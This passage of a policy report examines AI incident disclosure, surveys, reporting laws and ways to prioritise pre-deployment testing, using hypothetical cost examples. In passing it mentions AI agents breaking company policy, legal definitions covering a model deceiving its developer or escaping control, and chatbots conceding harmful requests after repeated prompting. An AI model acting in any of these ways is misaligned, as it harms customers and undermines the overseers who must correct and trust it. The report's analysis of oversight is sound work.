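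In 950 cases (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security weaknesses, but only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

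The 67% is less impressive than it looks, because much of the coverage of system failures could come from companies listing many risks. Before the incidents happened, companies had disclosed the risk type for 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms. When the researchers randomly shuffled risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the figures were 54% and 29%. Chance therefore can't explain why companies so rarely disclosed the social harms beforehand.

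Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over a decline in the quality of public information. This explanation is plausible, although the study observed disclosures, not costs.

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of cases where they provided the AI, but in 24% of cases where they only deployed it. Hospitals, insurers and banks often deploy systems that other companies built, so their securities filings may be especially uninformative. American law firms don't sell shares to the public, so securities filings don't cover them.

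Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seldom revised their warnings in response to a particular event, and investors can't tell from a warning that AI "may" cause harm whether it already has.

British annual reports allow a rough comparison between sectors. *The AI Risk Observatory*, which found almost no descriptions of actual AI harm, also counted how many reports mentioned using AI and how many mentioned it as a risk. The last column below shows the second count divided by the first.

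| Reports published in 2025 | Mention using AI | Mention AI as a risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 45% | 47% | 1.04 |
| Health | 38% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Energy | 21% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Data infrastructure (20 reports) | 55% | 10% | 0.18 |
| London's main stock market | 56% | 58% | 1.04 |
| London's junior stock market | 30% | 6% | 0.21 |

Finance and health companies mention AI risk about as often as they mention using AI, so the stricter supervision of banks has no obvious effect. However, the finance group doesn't represent banks well, because 292 of its 461 companies are investment funds.

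The two stock markets differ much more. Companies on the junior market follow lighter governance rules and are much less likely to mention AI as a risk, even after adjusting for their lower use of AI. They are also smaller, and the data provider had only about 28% of their reports, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

Most of these warnings are vague. In 2025, 41.2% of all the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% explained how the harm could happen and described concrete controls.

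### What companies admit in surveys

Anonymous surveys record many more failures than company filings do. *Human by Design* (2026), by the British standards and certification company BSI, cites a companion study in which 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year and only 38% had an AI governance programme. The companion study came out in October 2026 and also found that fewer than half of businesses had a formal process for managing incidents, according to *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026).

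IBM commissioned a similar survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

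If each of those executives had a different incident in mind, this one survey would represent about 2,600 incidents, compared with 1,597 in the entire AIID in late July 2026. But some executives may work for the same company, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside the companies involved.

An earlier IBM survey of 2,000 technology leaders implies an even larger gap. It found that the average company had 54 AI incidents in a year, about 17% of them severe, according to Ad Hoc News' *German Firms Face AI Governance Crisis as EU AI Act Penalties Loom* (2026). If each leader represented a different company, that would be 108,000 incidents, roughly 18,000 of them severe. Even if nine in ten of the severe incidents were exaggerated or trivial, the rest would outnumber all the incidents in the AIID.

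Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 31% of 685 chief information officers had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. Springer Professional describes a survey in which 95% of senior executives had experienced negative consequences from AI at work. The sponsors also have an interest in alarming results. BSI sells certification, and IBM and Dataiku, which commissioned the survey of information officers, sell software for managing AI.

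Many companies also lack the records to answer accurately. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reports that only 32% of companies in an earlier BSI study had a process for logging problems with AI tools. Automated monitoring doesn't fully replace such a process. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

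Judging by these surveys, most AI failures very likely never become public. But the published results aren't broken down by the five sectors, so they don't show whether AI fails less often at closely supervised firms.

### When oversight changed on a known date

A change in the rules gives a better test, especially if it affects prevention or recording but not both. The best example comes from mining, where in 2010 the US Congress required listed mine owners to put their safety records in their financial reports. A government agency already published those records, so the rule changed who was likely to read them without making more injuries public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared the mines the rule covered with mines it didn't. Relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

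Allmendinger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disclosure can reduce harm. The evidence is good because the comparison group helps rule out a general improvement in mine safety as the explanation. But an AI reporting rule might have a smaller effect, because a biased credit decision is much harder to notice and attribute than a mining injury.

Something similar happened after a public audit of AI. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the tests, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This comparison is weaker than the one between mines because Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates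 are unknown.

Other rule changes mainly affected recording. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. By mid-May 2022 they had reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving. No comparable national count existed before the order, so these figures can't show whether the roads became safer. The regulator relaxed the order in 2025 and exempted some minor crashes, so a fall in reports since then wouldn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

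Medical devices are an even clearer example. The FDA used to let some manufacturers report malfunctions in a database that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that the public database had 84 reports about surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports, so the public count for 2016 rose more than a hundredfold without any change in the staplers.

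More disclosure can also make records less informative. Before 2011, companies that warned investors about cyberattacks were more likely to suffer one later. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk, because companies began to include warnings even if they weren't particularly exposed.

These cases support both effects of oversight, but none tests the effect of requiring AI incident reports across the five sectors. Researchers could use Europe's new rules to test this if they collected data on harm and exposure before the rules took effect.

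### Who must report AI incidents

Four legal provisions are specifically about AI incidents. They leave out most of the harms on record in the five sectors.

| Provision | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
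| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours | 2027 |

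Article 73 has two dates because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Deployers mainly have to inform the provider, but must report to the authorities themselves if they can't reach the provider.

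Article 73's coverage of the five sectors is patchy:

- **Legal services:** The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not the tools lawyers use to draft filings. Most invented citations will therefore fall outside Article 73.
- **Healthcare:** Many AI medical devices are high-risk. Device law already requires injury reports, so Article 73 adds only breaches of fundamental rights. General chatbots usually fall outside it.
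- **Insurance:** The list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A private insurer's use of a tool like nH Predict probably wouldn't qualify.
- **Finance:** Systems that score people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so discrimination like that alleged against Earnest could be reportable. Trading software isn't on the list.
- **Manufacturing:** Reporting will depend largely on the separate rules that the European Commission must write for machinery.

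The other three provisions apply to model developers, whatever sector their customers work in. A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model has no duty to report under any of them.

The American laws also set a very high threshold. California's definition covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, before the state adopted California's definition.

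These duties may add little to public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European incident reports will go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either. Article 73 could therefore reduce harm without adding many entries to the public record. Researchers who relied on counts based on press reports might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

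### The case for more reporting, and its costs

In the United States, Georgetown's CSET has called for comprehensive incident tracking and mandatory reporting (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*). The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database to which companies would report incidents (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). The AI Incident Database compares AI with aviation, which became much safer as the industry learned from its failures.

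*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and major outages, and have companies disclose them through the existing filing system. The proposal follows a 2023 rule that gives listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material. This would be fairly cheap, because listed companies already file reports. But it would miss harms that cost the company little, and it wouldn't cover law firms or most small businesses.

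One objection to a reporting duty is the burden on regulators. If the 2,000 companies in IBM's earlier survey each reported 54 incidents a year, and officials spent an hour on each incident, regulators would need about 60 full-time staff. Requiring reports only for the 17% of incidents that were severe would cut this to about ten. A severity threshold is therefore probably essential, though it would exclude minor harms that affect many people, such as slightly worse loan terms for a whole group.

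Liability is harder to deal with. Plaintiffs could use an incident report as evidence, so a company might record fewer problems or avoid looking for them. Requiring companies to report only the incidents they know about could even give them another reason not to look. Aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and by giving those who do some protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels, and the choice between a regulator and another agency.

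Confidential reports help engineers learn, but outsiders can't use them to compare sectors. An agency could keep the reports private and publish totals by sector and type of harm. It should also publish how often organisations used each kind of system, because otherwise a sector that reported honestly would look more dangerous than one that didn't.

More reports would also bring more noise. The OECD's monitor already has an entry, *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), about a poll on weak AI governance. The poll may be a useful warning, but it doesn't describe a particular event. A compulsory form could prevent such entries by requiring companies to give the system, the date and the harm, although they might still send in trivial reports to protect themselves.

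The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for serious harms that victims can't trace to AI, such as discriminatory lending or wrongly denied care. It is weaker for invented legal citations, because opponents and judges already expose many of them.

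## Where evaluation before deployment matters most

Better incident reports will take years to build up, and until then organisations have to choose which AI systems to test before deployment. Testing costs money, so it makes sense to start where a test would prevent the most harm. The following rule puts this in numbers. The rule is an illustration, not an established formula, and its numbers are hypothetical.

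**value of testing first = expected harm × share that only the test would prevent − cost of the test**

Expected harm is exposure times the harm rate times the average loss from each harm, counting only the harm left after users' usual checks. A test prevents harm only if it reveals a fault and somebody fixes it. The share of expected harm credited to testing leaves out any harm that later checks would have prevented anyway. For example, if testing would prevent half of the harm, but monitoring after launch would have prevented 40% of that half, the share is 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

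### A legal tool and a claims tool

Suppose two AI tools are due for new versions. One drafts legal documents and the other decides health insurance claims. An evaluator can test only one of them, and expects each new version to do about as well as the old one did last year.

| | Legal drafting tool | Claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Faulty outputs | 1% | 2% |
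| Faults that nobody catches | 20% | 90% |
| Harms | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Loss per harm | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total harm | $10 million | $36 million |
| Recording rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 18 |

The legal tool has 11 times as many recorded incidents, but the claims tool does 3.6 times as much harm. If each test costs $500,000 and prevents 30% of the tool's harm, testing is worth $2.5 million for the legal tool and $10.3 million for the claims tool, after subtracting the cost of the test.

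Claims decisions may be harder to test because experts can disagree about how much care a patient needed. But the claims tool should come first unless its share falls below 8.3%.

This ranking depends on a recording rate of 0.5%, but an evaluator with 18 records would normally have to guess what fraction of the harms they represent. If the rate is 5% instead, 18 records mean only 360 harms and $3.6 million of damage, and the legal tool should come first. The two tools swap places at a recording rate of 1.8%, where each does $10 million of harm.

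### What a random audit is worth

A random audit can show which tool does more harm even if the recording rate is unknown. Auditors pick past decisions at random, whether or not anyone complained, and judge whether each one turned out to be right. In the example, 1.8% of claims decisions cause harm if the recording rate is 0.5%, but 0.18% do if it is 5%. Auditors who reviewed 1,000 decisions would find about 18 harmful ones in the first case and about two in the second. An evaluator who chose the claims tool only if the auditors found more than five harmful decisions would pick the wrong tool at most about 1% of the time.

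Suppose the evaluator thinks the two recording rates are equally likely. The claims tool's expected harm is then $19.8 million, so without an audit the evaluator would test it. Half the time this would be the wrong choice, and testing the legal tool instead would prevent another $1.92 million of harm (30% of the $6.4 million difference). The audit is therefore worth about $960,000, and at $200 a file it would cost $200,000.

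This calculation assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. If they marked 2% of the correct decisions as harmful, they would add about 20 false errors in 1,000 files, which would obscure the difference between 18 and two. A second reviewer would need to check every decision that the first one marked as wrong. Auditing files one at a time also can't reveal group discrimination like that alleged against Earnest.

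A new tool has no past decisions to audit. The evaluator could audit an older version, a small pilot or a similar tool elsewhere, though the results might not apply to the new one. The US health department's inspector general has shown that auditing past decisions is practical, by having experts re-examine a sample of insurers' denials.

### Priorities from past incidents

The simplest way to set priorities is to start where incidents have already happened. The organisations behind incident databases hope developers will learn from past failures. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their incident data, which could include the cost of each incident, a detail public databases rarely record. Ranking the five cases by past incidents puts invented citations first.

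Past incidents can suggest what to test for, but incident counts can't show which tool does more harm. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson presents a chart of the growth in recorded incidents and warns that most harms from AI go unreported.

Incident data can also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If so, last year's losses may have come from systems quite different from those that now need testing.

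### The European Union's high-risk list

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must test "high-risk" systems and meet other requirements before putting them on the market. A system can be high-risk because it is, or helps keep safe, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

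The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not lawyers' drafting tools. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), classification depends heavily on a system's exact purpose. A system that only sets a loan's interest rate isn't high-risk, even if it uses the credit score, and neither is one whose main purpose is detecting fraud. In health insurance, a system that sets premiums is high-risk, but one that manages claims isn't.

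The exclusion for claims would probably exempt a tool like nH Predict from the requirements. The law firm William Fry, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026), also reads the guidelines as excluding claims management. But the list separately covers systems that decide on public benefits, including healthcare, on behalf of a public authority. That rule might cover a private insurer running a public programme, as Medicare Advantage insurers do in the United States. The guidelines are only a draft. They won't be binding even when final, and the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

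The distinction between premiums and claims is hard to justify by expected harm. A patient may lose more from a wrongly denied stay in a nursing facility than from a slightly higher premium. The Commission acknowledges that claims systems can affect people's enjoyment of their insurance, but excludes them because checking a claim is a different task from assessing a customer's risk.

Lawmakers can put a use on the list because a mistake would be serious, even if there is no record of incidents and victims would never find out about it. This makes the list better suited to lending than incident counts are.

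Its main practical weakness is delay. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027. The text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

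Systems already on sale may be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). A company that launched a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could avoid requirements that would apply to an identical system launched a month later. This rule gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system fairer.

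### Dangerous capabilities, whatever the sector

AI developers and government institutes often set testing priorities by what a model can do, regardless of who will use it. They check, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If the model crosses a threshold that its developer set in advance, the developer adds safeguards before release or holds the model back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies of this kind, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for similar dangers.

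The EU uses this approach alongside its list. The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research. Under a code of practice, providers of the most capable models describe in a Safety and Security Framework how they manage large-scale risks. The framework must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

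One test of a model can protect people in every sector that uses it. This approach also has some support from experts. Thompson reports that a panel of more than 270 experts ranked AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, models with dangerous capabilities, and competitive pressure to cut corners highest among severe risks for the next five years, and gave each a 7% to 22% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

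Those percentages shouldn't go straight into the priority rule. The experts also thought that each of 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. They
 were using a scale that defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. The experts may have expected several of the risks to contribute to the same disaster, but people probably also find it hard to give small enough numbers on such questions.

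Capability tests are also a poor guide to the five cases, because none of them needed a dangerously capable model. Earnest's lending models couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, so testers looking for dangerous capabilities would have had no reason to examine them. An evaluator who had to choose one case would probably pick legal drafting, but only because drafting tools usually run on general-purpose models.

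### Insurance premiums

Insurers lose money if they misjudge which AI systems will fail, so their prices could show where to test, but those prices are currently not very informative. Trout and colleagues explain that most AI losses fall under existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. Some insurers have started to exclude these losses. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

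Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit AI cover and base its price on tests. They give a schematic formula:

**premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

- **Severity** is the cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including similar ones without AI, and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do damage.
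- **Probability** is how often the system fails per unit of use. There is too little loss data to calculate this, so insurers would run the system on realistic tasks and count the failures.
- **Exposure** is how much the customer uses AI. Company size is the usual stand-in, but the provider's usage data would be better.
- **System** adjusts the price for features such as human oversight and protection against attacks.
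- **Sector** adjusts it for the setting. Trout and colleagues rate an AI agent in financial services as riskier than the same agent managing a shop's stock, because its errors can lead to regulatory action, legal liability and market losses.
- **Accumulation** adds a charge for the chance that one fault will hit many customers at once.

Insurers already price some other risks this way. Nuclear insurers, for example, have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

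There is some evidence that insurance can reduce losses. In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite, insured companies' losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain if this market grows.

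A more basic problem is that insurers price the losses they will have to pay, not all the harm a system does. Suppose victims in the invented example receive compensation only for recorded harms. The insurer would expect to pay $1 million for the legal tool (200 × $5,000) and $180,000 for the claims tool (18 × $10,000). With a 20% profit margin and no other adjustments, the premiums would be $1.25 million and $225,000. The legal tool would cost more than five times as much to insure, even though the claims tool does 3.6 times as much harm.

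Better tests wouldn't correct this. The insurer would learn from them how often the claims tool was wrong, but would still expect very few of the victims to claim successfully.

The company using the claims tool has the same weak incentive. It expects to pay $180,000 in compensation, so a $500,000 test looks like a waste of money, even though the test would prevent $10.8 million of harm. This is a strong argument for making some tests compulsory where victims can't trace their losses.

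### Which case would come first

The table applies the four approaches to the five cases. The insurance column is a judgement based on the formula, because Trout and colleagues don't rank these cases.

| Case | Past incidents | EU high-risk list | Dangerous capabilities | Insurance premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | **First** | Not high-risk | **First**, by default | Moderate, as penalties are usually small |
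| Surgical navigation | Second | Probably high-risk, from August 2028 | Not a priority | High, as injuries can lead to large claims |
| nH Predict | Joint last | Probably not high-risk | Not a priority | Low, if few patients win compensation |
| Earnest's lending models | Third | **First**: high-risk, from December 2027 | Not a priority | **Probably first**: finance, with automatic refusals |
| Factory robots | Joint last | Covered by separate machinery rules | Not a priority | Low, as most claims are small |

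No approach puts nH Predict first, although it is the case most like the claims tool in the example. Nobody has measured its error rate, so it may not do the most harm, but its ranking suggests that a system could do a great deal of hidden damage and stay near the bottom of all four lists. Insurance claims are therefore a good place to start random audits.

The approaches also serve somewhat different purposes, so an evaluator can use more than one. Capability tests are for developers of general-purpose models, while the other three can help a hospital or a bank decide which of its own tools to examine.

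### What tests before launch can miss

High expected harm justifies a test only if the test can find the faults that matter. Trout and colleagues recommend four kinds of test, each of which misses some kinds of fault.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give many models the same standard questions | How one particular installation will behave |
| Performance evaluation | Run the system on tasks like those it will face | Rare faults and unusual users |
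| Red teaming | Attack the system in a structured way | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Chaos testing | Introduce faults on purpose, such as corrupting one AI agent's output, and see whether they spread | Combinations of faults that nobody tried |

Some harms depend on what people do with an AI system's output, so testing needs to include real users. A test of nH Predict alone could have shown that its estimates were accurate on average but missed the alleged pressure on staff to follow them.

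In an Oxford-led study of chatbots as medical advisers, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them medical scenarios directly. Members of the public who used the same models for the same scenarios did so less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out important details or didn't follow good suggestions. Testing a system with its intended users would reveal much of this gap, but it costs more than testing the software alone.

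**Deliberate misuse.** Unlike ordinary users, criminals try to defeat a system's safeguards, and they can keep trying after testing ends. Trout and colleagues note that a chatbot that at first refuses a harmful request will often give way by the tenth message. Red teaming shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers found. If a red team gets a system to leak 1,000 customer records, a more skilled attacker may get a million. Trout and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that red teaming shows the upper limit of how badly a system can fail.

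**Systems that change.** A test covers only the version tested. The provider may update the model a month later, or the deployer may change its instructions or connect it to new data. Newer versions of free ChatGPT sometimes invented more citations than older ones, so a law firm that had tested only an older version could have trusted a newer one too much. Trout and colleagues recommend frequent retesting, for example every quarter.

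A system that does well in testing can do badly in use because real cases differ from the test cases. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis alert on more than 38,000 hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments" and consider them more useful for spotting trends than for pricing a particular system.

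Each of these problems lowers the share of harm that a test prevents, which the priority rule takes into account. If testing the claims tool prevented only 1% of the harm, it would save $360,000 but cost $500,000, and the money would be better spent on monitoring.

### Where monitoring does better

Monitoring is better than testing at finding rare faults because it can cover many more uses. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of triggering it, and testers would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance. A tool that handles a million requests a year will produce the fault about ten times in that year, so a company that checks the tool's outputs has a good chance of finding it.

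Fixing problems after deployment works best for small harms that someone can spot and undo. The provider of a legal drafting tool could automatically look up every citation the tool produces. If an update made the tool invent more cases, the provider would see the change within days and could go back to the old version. Testing each update thoroughly in advance might cost more than the few errors that got through.

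Monitoring works less well when nobody can easily recognise a mistake. Trout and colleagues want insurers to receive data from model providers, including which model version a customer uses, how often filters block requests and whether steps that need human approval are working. These signals can show that a system is behaving differently, but not whether a patient needed another week of nursing care, so a claims tool also needs random audits.

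A gradual launch combines testing and monitoring. If the claims tool first handled 1% of a year's decisions, or 2,000, it would cause about 36 harms, costing $360,000. Auditing all 2,000 decisions at $200 each would cost $400,000 and give the insurer a good estimate of the error rate before the tool handled the other 198,000. Britain's financial regulator already helps firms test AI in real markets in a similar way. But a gradual launch still harms some people, so it is a poor choice when a single failure could kill someone.

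### Harms that can't wait for a first incident

Waiting for incidents is the wrong approach to rare and very severe harms. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, more than twice that of the legal and claims tools combined. Yet it has a 95% chance of running for 50 years without an incident. Someone who set testing priorities based on recorded incidents would almost certainly put it last.

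Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and companies stopped investing as a result.

One objection is that nobody can reliably estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the expected harm would be only $100,000 a year, and a $500,000 test might not be worthwhile. Someone could justify almost any test by pairing a made-up probability with a large enough disaster.

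A capability test can reduce this uncertainty. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Testers can establish whether a model has such an ability before release, though they would still have to estimate how likely someone is to misuse it.

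Testing before deployment also needs to cover correlated failures, which hit many organisations at once through a shared model or supplier. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for supplying AI models to businesses. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million.

| | Each firm's system fails independently | All firms share one fault |
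|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| A typical year | About ten failures | No failures |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | Practically zero | 90% |
| Loss if every firm fails together | Almost impossible | $1 billion |

The expected loss is the same, but the incident record is very different. Evaluators would soon have plenty of independent failures to learn from, whereas with a shared fault they would probably see no incidents for ten years and then a $1 billion loss all at once. The damage might also be worse than from 1,000 separate failures. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere if one hospital's system stops working, but not if every hospital in the region depends on the system that failed.

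Testing is also much cheaper when firms share a model. Testing 1,000 separate systems at $500,000 each would cost $500 million and prevent at most $10 million of harm a year. Testing the shared model once would cost $500,000 and, with a share of 30%, prevent an average of $3 million of harm a year.

Market share overstates how closely failures are linked, because customers use different versions of a model, give it different instructions and add their own safeguards. Trout and colleagues think the risk of simultaneous losses is currently low, or at least manageable if insurers exclude it, but expect it to grow quickly as firms give AI more important work. Excluding these losses protects insurers but leaves firms to pay for them. It may also lead to long disputes, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the shared model or the firm's own setup caused a loss.

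A hospital or bank would still need to test its own version, because a test of the shared model can't find mistakes that each firm makes during setup. But a single firm has little reason to pay for the shared test, because it would bear the whole cost and receive only a thousandth of the benefit. The provider is better placed to run it, and a regulator or a group of insurers could require the results before firms depend on the model.
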